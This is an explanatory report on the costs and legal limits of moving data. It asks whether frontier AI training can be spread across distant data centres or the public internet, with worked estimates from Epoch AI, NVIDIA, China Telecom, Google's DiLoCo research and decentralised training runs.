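Companies and governments have added costs to moving data that are unrelated to the cables. Large cloud companies generally charge customers to take data out but not to bring it in. The World Bank lists these exit fees among the drawbacks of the cloud for customers who move a lot of data. The fees in the table are small compared with a model's value, but they can matter to a customer who moves large volumes every day. They also discourage customers from splitting their work between rival clouds.

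The European Union's Data Act is now removing part of this cost. Since September 2025 it has limited what cloud companies may charge customers who switch to another provider, and from 12 January 2027 it will ban these charges, including exit fees. Companies may still pass on the cost of data transfers to customers who use two clouds side by side. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped exit fees for departing customers in early 2024. A government that wanted to make moving data more expensive would have to reverse a policy that Europe adopted to increase competition.

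Customs duties would be a more direct way to do it. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to impose duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed this moratorium at later conferences. In 2024, they extended it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, after which it would expire unless they renewed it again.

Expiry would allow governments to charge duties, but each would still have to choose a rate and find a way to collect it. Some have given up that option in other treaties, such as the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which prohibits duties on digital products. Indonesia added software and other digital goods to its tariff schedule in 2018, but at a rate of zero. Valuation would be a particular problem for AI, because when a company copies its own weights from one of its data centres to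 another, there is no sale and so no price on which to charge a percentage.

### Data localisation

Many governments restrict the movement of data with legal rules rather than charges. Data localisation laws require companies to keep or process certain data within the country, and milder laws allow transfers abroad only under certain conditions. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, count 172 countries and autonomous regions that had some restriction on sending personal data abroad by 2024. They also tested whether such laws attract data centres.

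They used a language model to rate each country's main privacy law on a seven-level scale, from no restriction to case-by-case approval of every transfer, and checked a large sample of the ratings by hand. They then compared the number of new data centres before and after a country first adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), using countries that had not yet done so as the comparison group. More than 60 countries adopted such rules during the study period.

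Across all countries, the estimated increase was 0.8 data centres a year, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The increase was clearer in countries with above-median GDP, at about 1.2 a year, or 40% more than before the change. Countries with smaller economies showed no measurable effect, probably because few companies find it worthwhile to build a data centre for a small market.

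Two checks make it more plausible that the laws caused the increase in data centres. The laws had no effect on data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which doesn't use personal data, and there was no sign that the additional data centres came at the expense of neighbouring countries. The researchers could not rule out that companies had diverted data centres from more distant hubs. They also counted sites rather than capacity, so a small server hall counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

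Earlier studies had found that the GDPR reduced firms' demand for compute, which seems to conflict with a rise in construction. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two with a model in which the law acts as a quota, so that a firm must do at least a given share of its computing at home. When foreign compute is cheaper, the average price the firm pays is:

average price = foreign price + required domestic share × (domestic price − foreign price)

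Suppose a firm can buy a unit of compute for $1.00 abroad or $1.15 at home, and a new law raises the share it must buy at home from 20% to 50%. Its average price rises from $1.03 to $1.075, or a little over 4%. If each 1% rise in price reduces the firm's use of compute by about 2%, its total use falls by about 8%, but its domestic use more than doubles. If domestic compute were much more expensive, total use could fall so far that domestic use fell too. The evidence partly fits this reasoning, because new data centres increased more in countries with cheaper electricity.

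Localisation has only a small effect on cost, and it gives companies a reason to build in more countries, which is awkward for a policy of slowing AI because it works against consolidation. It also affects some AI activities much more than others. Laws on personal data can determine where a company may process a hospital's records, so they directly affect inference for that hospital. They restrict sending a finished model to another country far less, so a company can often comply by running the model where the data already is.

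Governments can also agree to let a country keep legal control of data it stores abroad. In 2017 Estonia set up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a data centre where Estonian-owned servers hold backups of the country's most important records. The World Bank reports that the two countries gave the facility the same rights as a conventional embassy, so Estonia keeps legal control of the data. Monaco set up its own data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021.

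## Can one training run be spread over distant data centres?

Exchanging gradients over a 100-gigabit link, as in the earlier example, could add months to a training run. But a large company can lay or lease its own fibre, with tens of thousands of times that capacity, between its sites. If that capacity is enough for distant sites to work as one, a law capping the size of each site would do little to limit the size of training runs.

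### Ways of dividing a training run

A large language model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of weights and passes the result to the next. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this work among chips. The methods differ mainly in how often the chips have to communicate.

In data parallelism, described earlier, groups of chips split each batch and average their gradients once per step. Every group needs a copy of the whole model.

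In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the layers, and the batch moves from group to group as on an assembly line. The later groups would sit idle until the first had finished, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. Engineers call the remaining idle time the bubble. *GeoPipe* (Jiawei Zhang, 2025) ran a pipeline across several data centres with Huawei chips. Computing and sending data at the same time reduced the bubble by up to 79%.

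Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across chips, which have to combine partial results after every one or two multiplications. Expert parallelism, used for models whose layers contain many alternative blocks, or "experts", also requires chips to exchange data in every layer, to send each word to the right experts and collect the results.

Developers usually combine these methods. The training run for Falcon-180B, for example, divided the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the multiplications 8 ways, which required 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

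Distance matters most for tensor parallelism. Suppose a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each, and the chips communicate after every multiplication, on both the forward pass (making predictions) and the backward pass (computing gradients). Each training step then needs 480 exchanges, one after another. Inside a data centre, these add about 4 milliseconds, using Epoch AI's assumed latency of 9 microseconds. If the chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, each signal would take 5 milliseconds and the exchanges would add 2.4 seconds. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so the same distance adds about 10 milliseconds for the round trip. NVIDIA therefore recommends using data and pipeline parallelism between sites and keeping tensor and expert parallelism within each site.

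### How distant sites add up their gradients

Training runs usually combine gradients with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every participant with the same total. In a ring all-reduce, each site sends data only to its neighbours.

Suppose four sites form a ring, and each divides its gradient into four quarters. In the first round, site A sends its first quarter to B, B sends its second quarter to C, C sends its third to D, and D sends its fourth to A. Each site adds its own values for the quarter it received and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each site has the complete sum for one quarter. In three more rounds, the sites pass these sums around the ring until each site has all four.

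By then each link has carried one and a half times the size of the gradient. With more sites this rises towards twice the size, but never beyond it. If the sites send data both ways around the ring at once, each direction carries half, so for a ring of *M* sites:

data per link, each way = (*M* − 1) ÷ *M* × size of the gradient

Adding sites therefore barely increases the traffic on each link, though it lengthens the ring. The chips within each site can also add up their gradients first, so only one total per site has to cross the links between sites. NVIDIA calls this hierarchical all-reduce.

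### A ten-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes spreading a training run far larger than any so far over distant data centres. Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, but many gas power plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI picked 23 of them in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre next to each, joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

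Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of 72 chips each. In 100 days at 30% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as went into Grok 4. Epoch AI supposes that the developer trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The time available for each step depends on the batch size. Epoch AI estimates that batches of up to 1.1 billion tokens would be useful. At that size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps, so 100 days (8.64 million seconds) allows a little under 5 seconds of computation per step.

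The time to synchronise is the time to push the gradient through the link plus the time the signal needs to travel:

synchronisation time = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth) + (distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre)

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 72 trillion × 16 = 1.15 petabits, where a petabit is a million gigabits. Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction, so sending the gradient takes 192 milliseconds. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres. Together these take about 220 milliseconds, or 4% to 5% of the computing time. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer, even if the chips did nothing while they waited. In practice the delay would be shorter, because a site can start sending the gradients of the last layers while it is still computing those of the earlier ones.

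The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2%. The network estimate is probably too low, because Epoch AI's price list has no entry for transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light. The ring would need about 345,000 of them, each running at 800 gigabits per second. At an assumed round price of $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion. The whole network would then cost 1.6% as much as the buildings and racks, which is still a small price for access to power.

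An ocean would be a bigger obstacle than a continent. MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of the capacity of one link in the example. Sending the 72-trillion-parameter gradient through it would take almost 6 seconds, so the run would last more than twice as long. The delay would be much smaller for models closer to today's size. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on over 30 trillion tokens, has 2 trillion parameters, so its gradient would cross the same cable in 0.16 seconds. A 100-day run on that many tokens would have about 18 seconds per step if it used batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Synchronising across the Atlantic would add only 1% or 2% to the run's length, although the developer would need the whole cable.

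### Where the example could go wrong

The estimate depends heavily on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy is worth little. Epoch AI got its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from experiments on much smaller runs. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a different rule:

critical batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

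For 2,000 trillion tokens this gives a batch size of about 276 million tokens, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The run would then need four times as many steps, each with only 1.2 seconds of computation. Synchronisation would add 18% to the training time instead of less than 5%, or up to 18 days for a 100-day run. Raising the bandwidth to 16 Pbps would cut this to about 8%, and overlapping communication with computation could reduce it further. A smaller batch size therefore increases the delay caused by distance, but still doesn't rule out the run.

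A second objection comes from Epoch AI's earlier work on data movement inside clusters. It found that with 2024 methods and hardware, a three-month run above about 2 × 10^28 operations would be inefficient, because the chips would spend more time moving data than computing. The ten-gigawatt run is more than twice that size, and Epoch AI's example assumes that engineers have already solved the problems inside each site. That may be reasonable, because the earlier limit also depended on the batch size. With the rule by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, efficiency starts to fall only at about 3 × 10^30 operations, 60 times the size of the example.

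The same work also found a harder limit, called the latency wall. A bigger model trains on more data and so needs more steps, which must each be shorter if the run is to finish in a fixed period. Eventually the steps are too short for the chips to exchange results in every layer, however many chips the developer buys. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, a three-month run reaches this wall at about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^31 operations. Both limits would also apply within a single building, so they give a developer no reason to prefer one site over several.

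Lost packets are a more practical concern. Epoch AI allows for random errors in the fibre, which it expects to force about one packet to be resent per synchronisation. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) studies a worse problem, which occurs when gradients from a distant site arrive while the local chips are exchanging data. In a simulation of two sites with 32 chips each and a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds, the switch at the receiving end ran out of memory and dropped 91% of the incoming packets. The sender detected the loss only several milliseconds later and had to resend them, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. The paper proposes storing the packets in spare memory at the destination until the local burst is over. In simulations of realistic training, this shortened a full step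 by up to about 5%, which gives a rough idea of how much time the collisions waste.

A break in the cable between data centres disrupts training more than a shortage of capacity does. In tests by China Telecom, a state-owned operator, losing one 800-gigabit channel could cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, while a fibre break lasting more than a tenth of a second could halt training, according to the trade outlet Developing Telecoms. The operator addressed this by rerouting traffic within 50 milliseconds, which requires a spare route.

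Getting permission to lay the fibre could take longer than any of the engineering. Epoch AI expects permitting to be complicated for a route that crosses several states, and its estimate includes the cost of digging but not the months needed for permits. A company can avoid some of this delay by using fibre already in the ground. Microsoft built its network partly from new cables and partly from ones it had acquired years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. A government that refused permits for new routes would therefore slow some companies much more than others.

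### What companies have done

Google has used data parallelism between data centres since at least 2023. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, on groups of chips in several data centres, with data parallelism between the groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with groups of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour, but each one delayed it by only tens of seconds, and the system continued at about 97% of full speed while the failed chips recovered.

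These runs may not have covered much distance. Epoch AI estimates from Gemini 2.5's likely training compute that the model needed between two and 20 of these groups, and suspects that they were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in Ohio. Google now offers much larger systems. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) announced in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that the company can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. They did not report a training run of that size.

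The best public measurements over longer distances come from NVIDIA and China Telecom. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in Chicago, and then with half of the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. China Telecom has reported two tests. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom and Huawei, describes a test using two data centres 120 kilometres apart. *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* (Developing Telecoms) describes a test using 500 kilometres of fibre looped between Beijing and Tianjin, so the sites were less than 500 kilometres apart.

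| Test | Length | Chips | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Chicago and Ashburn | About 1,000 km apart | 3,072 | 96% |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km apart | 1,024 | 97% |
| China Telecom, Beijing and Tianjin | 500 km of fibre | 1,024 | 97% to 99% |

All three results come from companies that sell the technology, but they agree with one another and with Epoch AI's calculation. The tests were easier than a frontier run in one respect, because a small cluster takes longer over each training step, so a slow exchange between sites matters less. China Telecom's link carried 3.2 terabits per second, so sending a full set of 16-bit gradients for its 177-billion-parameter model would take about 0.9 seconds. That is tolerable if a step takes half a minute, but far too slow if a much larger cluster finishes the same step in one second. The larger cluster would need a proportionally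 faster link.

NVIDIA's test also shows that distance on a map is a poor guide to latency. Light in fibre needs about 10 milliseconds for the round trip over 1,000 kilometres, but NVIDIA measured 21, probably because the cable took a longer route and the equipment along the way added delay. The test still lost only 4% of its speed. By August 2026 NVIDIA was selling equipment for networks between distant data centres, which its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* advertises, so a developer no longer has to design such a network itself.

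In December 2025 Chinese state media reported the launch of a much larger network, the Future Network Test Facility, with 55,000 kilometres of optical links across 40 cities. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* cites the project director as saying that distant centres working together reach 98% of the efficiency of a single one. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the model, the number of chips or the distance between the centres.

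Microsoft has the most ambitious plan for linking very large sites. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and is connected to another in Wisconsin, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive said the goal was to combine the sites' computing power for one large training job, and that the company would also use the sites for inference and for generating data.

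The Wisconsin site became fully operational in June 2026, and the trade outlet ServerNews reported in *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* that it was connected to the Georgia site. Microsoft's (2026) announcement does not mention any training run that used chips in both states. The link therefore shows that Microsoft was willing to pay for the option of training across distant sites, but not that it has trained a frontier model this way. Scazzariello and colleagues state that Google and OpenAI have both trained models on geographically distributed clusters.

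Meta's plans suggest that Epoch AI's assumption about bandwidth is realistic. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 Pbps between a pair of regions, three to eight times that of each link in the ten-gigawatt example. The Prometheus cluster will occupy several buildings within one larger region. Ordinary switches have little memory for data in transit, so Meta has to limit the distance between some parts of the network. For the long links, it uses more expensive switches with more memory.

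### Why companies still build large campuses

Companies still pack chips together as tightly as they can. Before it planned Prometheus, Meta emptied five adjacent data centres to make room for one cluster of 129,000 H100s, according to the trade outlet Converge Digest. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the Fairwater buildings have two storeys to shorten the cables between racks. Even a company that links distant sites wants each one to be dense, because the exchanges inside every layer still have to happen within a site.

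A single campus also has fewer links that can fail, and it needs only one grid connection and approval in only one place. It is a safer investment too, because any training method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. A company with scattered sites could be at a disadvantage if researchers discovered a better method that needed more communication. Recent trends, however, are making it easier to spread the work across sites. More of the compute for developing a model now goes into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and both are easier to divide than the training in Epoch AI's example. Researchers are also working on low-communication training, which would reduce the need for dedicated fibre.

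Companies would spread out mainly because they couldn't get enough power in one place. Microsoft gives land and power as the reasons for putting its second Fairwater site so far from the first. Epoch AI cites a finding that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. It also cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year, but this spare capacity is scattered over many places. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, because a smaller one would be easier to replace if it went bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single sites they can power, and to link several of them once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

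A legal cap on the size of a site would have much the same effect as a shortage of power. If a government allowed no more than 800 megawatts in one place, a developer could still do the ten-gigawatt run, because none of Epoch AI's 23 sites is larger than that. The developer would lose a few days to a few weeks of training time and pay a little more for the network. Getting approval for 23 sites and the fibre between them would probably be harder.

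## Can training work over ordinary internet links?

The long-distance tests by NVIDIA and China Telecom used fast fibre between professionally run sites. Ordinary internet connections reach almost everywhere and need no new permits, but they are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), less than a thousandth of the speed of the 100-gigabit-per-second link in the earlier examples.

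Epoch AI works out how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over such connections if the participants exchanged full gradients after every step. V3 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and with batches of 63 million tokens that makes about 235,000 steps. In each exchange, a participant moves about twice the size of the gradient:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

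Each exchange would take a little over eight days, so 235,000 exchanges would take more than 5,000 years. Sending 16-bit numbers would only halve the time. Researchers have had to find ways to synchronise less often and send less data each time to make training over the internet practical.

### Synchronising less often

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each site trains an identical copy of the model on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. In the outer step, the sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model. Each site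 then copies the updated model and repeats the process.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. After 30 inner steps it is 0.44 at site A and 0.48 at site B. It has fallen by an average of 0.04, so the simplest outer step sets it to 0.46 at both sites. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which gives much better models than plain averaging. With momentum, each outer step includes part of the previous ones, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves further each time.

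With 500 inner steps, the sites communicate 500 times less, and the 5,000 years of exchanges fall to about 11. Epoch AI reports that quality fell only slightly at that setting in the original experiments. It falls because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and each site computes its gradients without the others' updates.

### Sending less data

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak. The link is idle most of the time, then has to carry the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to address this.

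They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised them at different times. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the sites exchange the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls by half.

The chips also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version.

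Their third change was quantisation, which means storing each number with fewer bits. They sent the differences as 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and found no loss of quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. In the DeepSeek example, this would cut the remaining 11 years of exchanges to about 16 months.

In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the combined method needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. The bandwidth requirement hardly grew with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, leaving more time to send the data. A developer who used more chips to shorten the steps would lose some of that extra time.

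The three changes may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train 1.5-billion-parameter models using only the second change, with data in transit for five steps. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Dividing the model into fragments therefore seems important for stability. Quality also suffers if the delay is much longer than five steps, so overlapping can hide only a limited amount of communication on a very slow link.

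Sparsification reduces the data further by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much.

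This would discard more than 98% of the changes if the method did not also use error feedback. Each participant keeps a record of what it has not yet sent and adds it to the next round:

new remainder = 0.95 × old remainder + latest change − what was sent

If a weight changes by 0.001 in every round, the change may be too small to send at first. But the unsent remainder grows towards 0.02, and the participant sends it once it is among the 64 largest in its block. The factor of 0.95 gradually shrinks old changes because they may no longer be useful.

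### The cost of more copies

DiLoCo performs worse as the number of copies grows. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of seven sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using 30 inner steps and up to eight copies. They compared the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo for three of the sizes.

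| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and it disappears with two copies. Charles and colleagues correctly predicted from these results that DiLoCo with two copies would also outperform ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo does better partly because the outer step is useful in itself. Even with a single copy, which saves no communication, DiLoCo had a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every size.

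Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. Using the same study, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, training with 10,000 copies (a little over four eightfold increases) would need about 6 times as much compute as centralised training to reach the same loss.

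This estimate extrapolates far beyond what the study tested. It could be too high, because the penalty falls with model size and a frontier model would be hundreds of times larger than the ones in the study. It could also be too low, because nobody has tested thousands of copies. Dividing a batch of 63 million tokens among 10,000 copies would give each only 6,300 tokens per step, about the length of a long magazine article. But a company with a few large sites would need only a few copies, and the measured penalty for that number is close to zero.

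### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site must reach the synchronisation point before any can continue, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and maintains the shared version of the model.

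In their experiments, the model has 24 fragments, and the learners synchronise a different one at each step. The syncer collects the fragment from whichever learners are ready, computes the outer step and sends the result back while the learners continue training. It has to hear from a minimum number of learners, usually just one, and then waits a little longer for others if there is time:

spare time = (steps allowed for the exchange × time per step) − (time to reach the minimum + time to synchronise)

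If the exchange may take two steps of 10 seconds each, it has 20 seconds in total. When the first learner reports after 3 seconds and synchronising takes 5, 12 seconds are left, and the syncer uses part of this time to include more learners. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since the last update and no weight to those that are offline. When an offline learner recovers, it copies the current state from another learner and rejoins the run.

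*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Existing internet connections between data centres can reach these speeds, so Google would not need to build a special network. These speeds are still 30 to 80 times as fast as a typical home upload. The run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This presumably compares the two methods on the same slow links, so it does not mean that four distant regions train faster than one large site.

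The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners scored an average of 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. Results were also similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters. After further training to follow instructions, the 5-billion-parameter model did worse than the conventionally trained one on a test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) but much better on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). These mixed results show no clear sign of lasting damage.

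Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. They then trained real models on far fewer chips, removing parts of each batch to imitate the failures. The table shows the "goodput", the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful work.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
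|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training that stops at each failure | 72% | 27% |
| Ordinary training that continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners | 98% | 88% |

Google's announcement compares the 88% with the 27%, which overstates the advantage for Google itself. Google already trained Gemini 2.5 with a system that could continue without failed chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison. Even against 58%, the new method would get about 50% more work out of the same hardware at 1.2 million chips. A developer might therefore divide a training run into loosely connected parts for reliability, even if all the chips were on one campus.

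The method also makes it easier to use chips that would otherwise be idle. In one experiment, eight learners used two types of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest learners were at least 18% behind the fastest. The model did about as well as one whose learners all waited for each other, without losing any time. In another experiment, the researchers quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run, as a company might do at night when fewer customers need its chips. The run took 38% less time, while ordinary training with the same extra chips took 20% less.

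### Training runs on the public internet

Google owns the chips in all four of its regions, but several smaller organisations have trained models on chips owned by many different people and published the results. The table lists the best-known runs. The operation counts use a common approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, and the comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4.

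| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as many |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as many |

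INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. At its peak it had 14 participants with eight H100s each. They computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising, so the chips were working 82% of the time.

Covenant-72B spent far less time on communication, although its model was seven times as large. Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, computed for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronised in 70 seconds, which kept the chips working 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These speeds seem too low, because each participant's compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 17 of them in 70 seconds takes nearly 4 Gbps. The limits may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately, in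 which case the run needed about the same bandwidth as Google's.

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B and earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network, so the organisers had to guard against useless or copied work. A program tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. If an update helped more with the other data, the participant had probably not done the assigned work and received a negative score. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

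Lidin and colleagues compared three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. The models had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the network. But Consilience shows that training a large model over the internet doesn't guarantee a useful one. Nous Research, its developer, describes the run as a test of whether such training was possible, and wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now concentrate on performance.

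These three runs required each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which excludes most home computers. Pluralis-8B instead used pipeline parallelism, which split the model into seven stages so that each participant held only one. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold to suit slow connections. Separate programs sent each piece of work along the fastest available route and avoided failed computers. Participants working on the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

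Over 40 days, 330 contributors took part, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would have, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. The lost efficiency matters less if the owners would otherwise have left their cards idle. In smaller tests on billion-parameter models, training still worked when some computers were ten times as fast as others, but it got worse when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

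0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced in March that it had trained a model larger than Covenant-72B, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. It said it had done so with China Mobile over 1 Gbps connections and was training the model again in public. A model's size doesn't show how much training it received, so the run may not have used more compute than Covenant-72B. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model more than ten times as large as Covenant-72B on the same part of the Bittensor network. No results seem to have followed so far. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reported that one team at a Bittensor conference in September instead presented a run with 8 billion parameters that had cost $6,500.

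### The supply of chips

*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion article supporting open networks, concludes from these runs that developers have answered every major objection, including cost and scale. The evidence for this is much stronger on the technology than on the supply of chips.

Epoch AI also expects that bandwidth will not limit internet training soon. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and moderate sparsification could let the same connections support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so the run would use 64 times as much compute. Sending data during training could allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would bring an INTELLECT-1-style run to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 3% of Grok 4's total,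 if the techniques work as well in combination as separately.

Such a run would need many more chips than any open network has assembled. In December 2025, the largest active network Epoch AI found was training Covenant-72B and had about a three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. Its organisers had to extend the training schedule partway through because it had too few participants to process the planned amount of data in time.

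Internet training has grown very quickly from a small base. Epoch AI found that the largest runs had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

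Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, and compares open networks with two earlier projects that pooled other people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar in size to the runs that produced the leading models of 2023 and early 2024. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount would buy AI hardware for roughly a gigawatt-scale site, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

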